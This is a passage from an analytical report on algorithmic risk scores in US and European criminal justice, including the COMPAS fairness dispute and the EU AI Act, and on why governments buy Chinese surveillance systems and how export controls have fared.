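The main evidence in favour of court scores is a simulation by Jongbin Jung and colleagues. In one unnamed jurisdiction, some judges released about half of defendants before trial, while others released almost 90%. Jung and colleagues estimated that if every judge had followed a checklist based only on the defendant's age and number of past failures to appear in court, the courts would have detained 30% fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct.

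Researchers who run this kind of simulation have to guess how detained people would have behaved if released. They usually look at similar people whom judges released. If judges noticed warning signs in court that were missing from the records, the detained group was riskier than it looked, and the estimate is too favourable.

The best-known legal challenge concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin in 2013 to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score. Loomis appealed on three main grounds:

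- The score reflected how groups behave, not how he would behave. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered in 2016 that the judge had not relied on the score alone. Chohlas-Wood adds that judges also predict from their experience of similar people.
- The company kept its formula secret, so he could not check it. The court held that seeing the inputs and the result was enough. Chohlas-Wood disagrees and wants the methods open to inspection.
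- The formula used gender. The court accepted this because it made the score more accurate.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Brookings commentary *Algorithms and sentencing* identifies a weakness in the state court's reasoning. The court approved the use of the score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. If so, the score served no purpose; otherwise, Loomis lost some of his liberty because of a calculation he could not examine.

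In a stricter ruling, a Kansas appeal court said that John Walls, who had seen only a summary of his risk assessment, must be able to see the questions, answers and individual scores. Such access lets a defendant correct a wrong fact, but it doesn't reveal how a company like the maker of COMPAS weighs the facts.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate, a property called calibration.

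Both can be right. In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffend. The groups differ only in their overall reoffending rate, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 750 | 250 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low scorers | 250 | 750 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
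| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, people with a high score | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

The scores are equally well calibrated for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. The opposite error is more common in group B, where half of reoffenders have low scores, compared with a tenth in group A. When groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can't make both error rates equal across groups.

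Chohlas-Wood calls ProPublica's reasoning a "substantial statistical flaw", because unequal false-positive rates can arise without a biased model. That is correct, so the unequal rates do not prove that the software is prejudiced, but the 300 people in group A were still wrongly labelled. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton leave the choice between the measures to human judgment, writing that fairness "is a human, not a mathematical, determination".

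Calibration is also a weak test by itself. A tool could ignore everyone's record and give each person the average for their group, say 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Those scores would be accurate on average, but a judge who detained everyone above 40% would jail all of group A and none of group B.

Biased records cause another problem because researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, not new crimes. Suppose 54% of high scorers in each group are rearrested, so the tool appears calibrated. If police arrest 90% of reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B, the true reoffending rates are 60% and 90%, so the same score reflects a much lower risk in group A.

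Chohlas-Wood recognises this risk and gives marijuana as an example. Black and white Americans use it at roughly equal rates, but courts have convicted Black people of possession more often. Chohlas-Wood recommends predicting convictions for violent crime instead, since these seem to match what is known about victims. That reduces the problem for violent crime but does not help with minor offences, where police have more choice about whom to arrest.

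*Reprogramming Fairness*, a law journal article, instead proposes directly equalising the error rates of sentencing scores, on the model of affirmative action in university admissions. Courts would probably have to apply different cut-offs to different races, so two people with the same estimated risk could be treated differently. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions makes such a scheme hard to defend in the United States.

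### From simulation to courtroom

Chohlas-Wood cites three studies of courts' use of risk scores. In Virginia, a study covering 2012 to 2014 suggested that pretrial detention and misconduct could both fall. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges released more people after a new tool was introduced in 2014, and misconduct did not change, although other reforms or trends could have contributed. In Kentucky, a study covering 2009 to 2016 found limited evidence that scores reduced incarceration, and no sign that judges' use of them affected racial groups differently.

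Kentucky is the most useful check on the 30% figure. The simulation assumed that judges would follow the checklist, but real judges can ignore it. Chohlas-Wood's five recommendations try to deal with this and the other problems:

1. Judges should keep the final decision, but explain in detail any departure from the tool's recommendation.
2. Anyone affected should be able to see how a tool calculates risk.
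3. Developers and courts should check the data for bias, especially the outcome that the tool predicts, and test whether the scores are calibrated.
4. New tools should estimate how much support would reduce a person's risk. Someone likely to miss court might attend after a text-message reminder, so a judge could order reminders instead of jail.
5. Governments should evaluate each tool when they introduce it and continue to monitor it.

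Chohlas-Wood admits that the discretion in the first recommendation may make decisions less accurate and less consistent. The fourth recommendation is the most original because it shifts the focus from who is dangerous to what would help. The fifth would have exposed Chicago's problems years earlier.

A Dutch case shows why monitoring matters even for an established tool. The country's probation service used OxRec, a reoffending risk score, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The justice ministry told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it.

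### The law in 2025 and 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction depends "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of personality. Authorities have been able to enforce this since August 2025, but about a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action.

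The ban would still allow most of the tools that Brookings authors discussed. It does not cover forecasts of places, so it would not have stopped PredPol. It also exempts software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, which would probably include a court risk score that a judge weighs with other evidence. Such systems count as "high-risk" and must have human oversight. Chicago's list comes closest to what the ban covers, since it scored people automatically without reference to any current offence.

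The United States has no equivalent national law. President Biden's orders on policing and AI led to the 2024 National Academies workshop, but President Trump revoked both orders in January 2025. Law professor Elizabeth Joh told the workshop that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and stops, was unlikely to restrain forecasting tools. Police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and courts let them combine many sources to establish it, so a forecast can be one of them.

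Federal agencies also have forecasting programs. In September 2026 Techdirt reported on an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' bank records and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A city's ban on predictive policing cannot stop a federal agency from making such forecasts. It also may not stop local officers from acting on them unless it covers outside tips.

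## Why do governments buy Chinese surveillance systems, and what did Brookings authors advise?

Brookings's Foreign Policy scholars studied surveillance technology as a Chinese export. In August 2019, Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole attributed its spread mainly to Beijing's strategy and recommended restricting the trade. In April 2020, Sheena Chestnut Greitens found that governments also bought the systems to address their own problems, especially crime, and recommended that the United States offer them an alternative.

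### A model of control from Xinjiang

Polyakova and Meserole wrote about "digital authoritarianism", the use of information technology by authoritarian governments to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. Their main example is Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. In 2014, after militants from Xinjiang carried out several deadly attacks, the national police began a campaign of mass arrests there. By 2019 up to a million people were in camps and prisons. From 2016 the authorities added many checkpoints with iris scanners, collected Uyghurs' DNA and made some of them install spyware on their phones. Every vehicle had to carry a satellite navigation system, which let police track people between checkpoints.

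Polyakova and Meserole feared that China would sell these methods to other repressive governments. They report that Ethiopia's security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor activists and journalists, and that Ecuador's 4,300 police cameras sent footage to its intelligence services. Venezuela hired ZTE to build a national identity card and a database that would include people's transactions and social media accounts. These cases show that governments abuse Chinese equipment, but they are weak evidence that China exports the Xinjiang system. Human Rights Watch described the Ethiopian monitoring in 2014 and Ecuador installed its system in 2011, before the checkpoints spread across Xinjiang.

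Russia sells a cheaper surveillance model than China does. Russian law requires telephone and internet companies to install equipment that copies all their traffic to the security service, and several former Soviet states have adopted similar systems. Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might spread further than China's because poorer governments can afford it.

They recommended that the United States and Europe restrict exports of the advanced processors and sensors that China could not yet make. Under their proposal, Washington would also label governments "digital authoritarian" if they routinely used mass surveillance "without adequate safeguards", and would impose heavy sanctions on companies, including Western ones, that supplied those governments. Democracies would develop a competing model of surveillance that protected civil liberties. The paper does not define adequate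 safeguards, and the United States itself had no federal law on police face searches.

### Why the counts run from 18 countries to more than 100

Polyakova and Meserole, citing the research group Freedom House, wrote that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems. Greitens and her team found Chinese police platforms in at least 80 countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and CSIS published figures between those two, and the manufacturer Huawei gave a higher one.

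| Source | Countries | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, 2018 | 18 | Chinese surveillance systems, among 65 countries it examined |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute, April 2019 | 43 | Chinese surveillance technology |
| CSIS, late 2019 | 52 | Huawei's Safe City projects |
| Greitens, April 2020 | 80 | Police platforms from any Chinese company, 2008 to 2019 |
| Huawei's report for 2018 | Over 100 "countries and regions" | Its own Safe City customers |

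A Safe City platform is a police command system that combines cameras, face and number-plate recognition and government databases. Greitens did not count a city that had only bought Chinese cameras. This strict definition should have lowered her total, so the higher figure probably reflects her team's wider search, which used company, government and news reports in four languages. Her total is also cumulative, so a country that adopted a platform in 2010 stays in it.

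Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate, and it declined to give Greitens a list of its customers. She concluded that the true number probably lay between the researchers' counts and Huawei's. None of these figures measures scale, since a system in one business district counts as much as a national network.

### Supply, demand and the Philippine cameras

China promotes information technology through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme for financing infrastructure abroad. Its state banks lend buyers the money. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment report found that more than half the countries with Chinese surveillance AI had joined the Initiative. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the countries that had not bought any had also joined.

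Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said they wanted to reduce crime and attract investment. A mayor, provincial governor or head of public safety often makes the first decision to buy. These officials may know little about national security and may need results before an election. Chinese companies sell closed, ready-made systems that cities can start using quickly, while the open systems that Washington prefers take longer to set up but are easier to adapt.

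A project in the Philippines shows both the demand for these systems and China's role in supplying them. During President Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a system of 12,000 cameras, which Huawei and a Chinese construction company would build. The Philippine government wanted to cut crime by 15% and improve police response times by 25%. China's Eximbank would lend 19.11 billion pesos, or 94% of the total cost of 20.31 billion pesos (about $400 million). Philippine legislators objected that a 2017 Chinese law could oblige Huawei to hand over data, and the interior secretary replied that only Filipinos would manage the project and its data. When Greitens wrote, construction was due to begin in early 2020.

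Across all countries, Greitens found that adoption of Chinese surveillance systems was more likely where crime was high and where the country was strategically important to China. Adoption had little relation to a country's level of democracy, and the adopters included France and Germany as well as Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. The paper gives no statistics for these findings and cites a book in progress instead, so readers could not judge how strong each relationship was.

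Her later work puts more weight on ties with Beijing. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) told a congressional commission that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology was whether a country had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. She drew this finding from a working paper with Edward Goldring. A government that wants Chinese help may seek both the partnership and the cameras, so the finding does not show that Beijing alone drives the technology's spread.

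According to Greitens, authoritarian leaders buy Chinese surveillance systems to help them stay in power, while other governments want to reduce violent crime and find China's offer quick and affordable. She expected Beijing to keep exporting the tools of authoritarian rule without imposing a single model on its customers.

Surveillance sales are also part of a larger trade in police assistance. *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), a report by Greitens, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein for the University of Texas's Strauss Center, covers both. In 2026 the centre reported that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, and had built police training facilities in at least four countries, including Costa Rica, a democracy.

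Greitens based her 2020 advice to Washington on why governments buy these systems. She recommended that American officials speak to mayors and governors as well as foreign ministries, adapt the message to each country, and talk less about China and more about what the United States can offer. She also proposed that American aid could help weak democracies write legal safeguards for systems they already own. She supported export controls and sanctions as additions to this approach. The plan's weak point is that her paper does not say who would build an alternative to the Chinese systems or who would match a Chinese loan for 94% of the price.

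### Ethnicity detection, standards and Western suppliers

Dahlia Peterson and Samantha Hoffman put more weight on how China designs its systems, arguing that Chinese exports carry greater risks because companies often design them for coercion. In December 2017, China's police ministry issued facial recognition guidelines that called for software to detect Uyghurs. By 2019, police in at least 12 projects appeared to have asked suppliers for this form of facial analysis. However, none of the exports Peterson and Hoffman describe involves foreign police using ethnicity detection.

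Two of their examples suggest that the laws of the buyer's country matter at least as much. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition, but French law bans using facial recognition in real time, so the city leaves those features unused. Myanmar's capital had 335 Huawei cameras when the army took power, and the army then removed the legal protections against warrantless surveillance.

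China also influences the rules for surveillance technology through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body that sets telecommunications standards. Greitens cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology since 2016, and that the ITU had approved half of them by late 2019. Many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopt ITU standards. Peterson and Hoffman write that the Chinese proposals go beyond technical matters by recommending uses for facial recognition, such as checking employees' attendance and helping police look for fugitives among visitors to public libraries.

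Peterson and Hoffman wanted the State Department to propose alternative standards and the government to subsidise companies that take part in standards-setting. Sending one engineer to do this work can cost $300,000 a year. Twelve of the 15 industry groups that answered a government enquiry also favoured subsidies, though their members would receive the money.

Western companies also supply surveillance technology. The French company Amesys sold Libya equipment that Muammar Gaddafi's agents used to spy on journalists, and Bahrain probably used technology from the German company Trovicor to intercept the messages of activists whom it then detained and abused. Chinese surveillance companies relied heavily on American chips.

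Peterson and Hoffman therefore advised democracies to start by using these tools responsibly at home. They said Congress should require a warrant for every face search in a criminal case, which is much stricter than the 72-hour tracking rule in the 2019 Senate bill, and ban searches for people who are protesting peacefully. They also wanted algorithms whose workings people can inspect, which is hard to achieve with neural networks. Better rules at home would protect Americans and make Washington's criticism of China more credible. Those rules would do less to change foreign purchases, because they would not give cities such as Manila a cheaper or faster system.

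### Do autocracies buy more from China?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tested the link with democracy on a larger dataset. Brookings published the first version as a working paper in January 2023. In the April 2025 revision, they count 1,636 international deals for facial recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The team started from the Carnegie report's sources, which yielded 313 deals, and then searched company websites and news reports. To avoid relying on Carnegie's choice of companies, they also checked 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database.

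They divided the 100 largest economies by their scores on Polity, a widely used rating of democracy. The average country in each group made the following number of deals:

| Average deals per country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share of the total | 9% | 26% |

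The table helps reconcile this study with Greitens's by showing how democracies can be about as likely as autocracies to own a Chinese system and still depend on China much less. Greitens compared countries with and without a Chinese platform and found that democracy made little difference. The second row is close to her comparison, and the gap between 1.6 and 2.2 deals could be chance, given how widely countries vary within each group. But mature democracies buy far more surveillance AI overall, mostly from other sellers, so China's share of their purchases is about a third of its share in the other group.

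Beraja and colleagues also compared China's surveillance sales with its exports of 16 other categories of advanced goods. After adjusting for national income and distance, they found that being an autocracy or weak democracy raised a country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI by 22 percentage points relative to those other goods. They found no such pattern in American exports. Unlike Greitens, they included sales to private businesses, but the result was almost the same for "smart city" deals alone.

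The data come largely from company announcements, and American companies may be reluctant to publicize sales to autocracies. That reluctance cannot explain the difference between Chinese surveillance sales and other Chinese exports. IBM, Microsoft and Google restricted some sales from 2018, but China's tilt towards autocracies was already visible in earlier deals, although it was smaller and less certain.

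Other evidence supports Greitens. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained which countries received the projects, but type of government did not. In their paper on Africa, which has the same title, they found that autocracies received 81% of Huawei's transfers to the continent. That figure shows a preference for autocracies only if they make up a much smaller share than that of African governments.

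### What the unrest result shows

Beraja and colleagues found that weak democracies and autocracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, these countries were about seven percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese company that year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 15 points. Allowing for each country's trend raises the estimate to about nine points, with a range that barely excludes zero.

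Purchases did not rise before the unrest or in the two years after it. No similar pattern appeared in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Beraja and colleagues read this as a sign that unrest causes governments to buy.

That is plausible, but annual figures cannot show which came first. A government could sign a contract in February and face protests that October. Large contracts also take time to negotiate, so some deals probably began before the unrest. A president's plan to rig an election could also lead to both the camera order and the protests. The measure of unrest, a computer's count of news events, is also broad. It includes demands, expressions of disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence.

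Beraja and colleagues also found that countries that bought more Chinese systems during unrest later saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. They suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's effort to tighten control, and do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less certain. Of the 21 undemocratic or weakly democratic countries that bought more from China during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

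### Local politics and the systems' effects

Political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2020) argued in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* that local politics matters more than Chinese strategy in determining who buys these systems and how they use them. She saw no campaign by Beijing to replace foreign governments with copies of its own. Saudi Arabia buys from American, British and Japanese companies as well as Huawei. In Ecuador, the government that took office in 2017 investigated its predecessor's abuse of the Chinese system.

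Weiss also asked how much repression there would have been without the technology, since a government that lacks cameras can still use informers and beatings. Carter and Carter's study comes closest to answering this. To estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei technology, they used data from countries that had not received it. In autocracies, the transfers led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, blocked websites and punishment of people for what they wrote online. They found none of these effects in democracies, and they attribute this to courts, legislatures, independent media and active citizens' groups.

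This is stronger evidence of harm than any available to the Brookings authors in 2019 or 2020, and it partly supports both sides. Chinese technology made repression worse, as Polyakova and Meserole feared, but only where political institutions allowed it, as Weiss argued. The causal link remains somewhat uncertain, because a ruler who has already decided on a crackdown may buy the equipment as part of it. The study covers telecommunications networks as well as police cameras, so it does not directly test Safe City platforms.

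Many buyers say they want to reduce crime, but the evidence on crime is much thinner. Huawei credits its systems with lower crime in Kenya and Ecuador, but in 2020 Greitens found almost no rigorous research on this outside China. A city that buys a platform to reduce crime is therefore relying mostly on the seller's claims. In *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, Greitens later set out a project to measure the systems' effects on public safety, human rights and democracy.

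### Have export controls worked?

The United States has followed much of Polyakova and Meserole's advice on restrictions. By 2022 it had put leading Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List, which limits their access to American technology, and had banned Americans from investing in some of them. Peterson and Hoffman doubted that this was enough. Thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the list and could still buy American parts, and the supply chains were too opaque to tell whether the listed companies had found substitutes. The investment ban named a subsidiary of SenseTime, a facial recognition company, instead of the parent company, which may have left a loophole. The State Department's guidance to American exporters was not binding.

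US technology still reaches China's surveillance system, according to a November 2025 report by Democrats on the House committee that deals with China, which Biometric Update covered in *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*. This shows that the controls are incomplete, but measuring how much they have slowed Chinese companies would require estimating what those companies would have built without them.

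Controls on chips for China also don't affect other sellers. An essay in War on the Rocks argued that Washington should seek restrictions on democratic suppliers as well as Chinese ones, and Polyakova and Meserole also proposed sanctions on Western companies. Such rules would cover sales like those to Libya and Bahrain, but they are harder to pass than restrictions on China because American and European companies would lose business.
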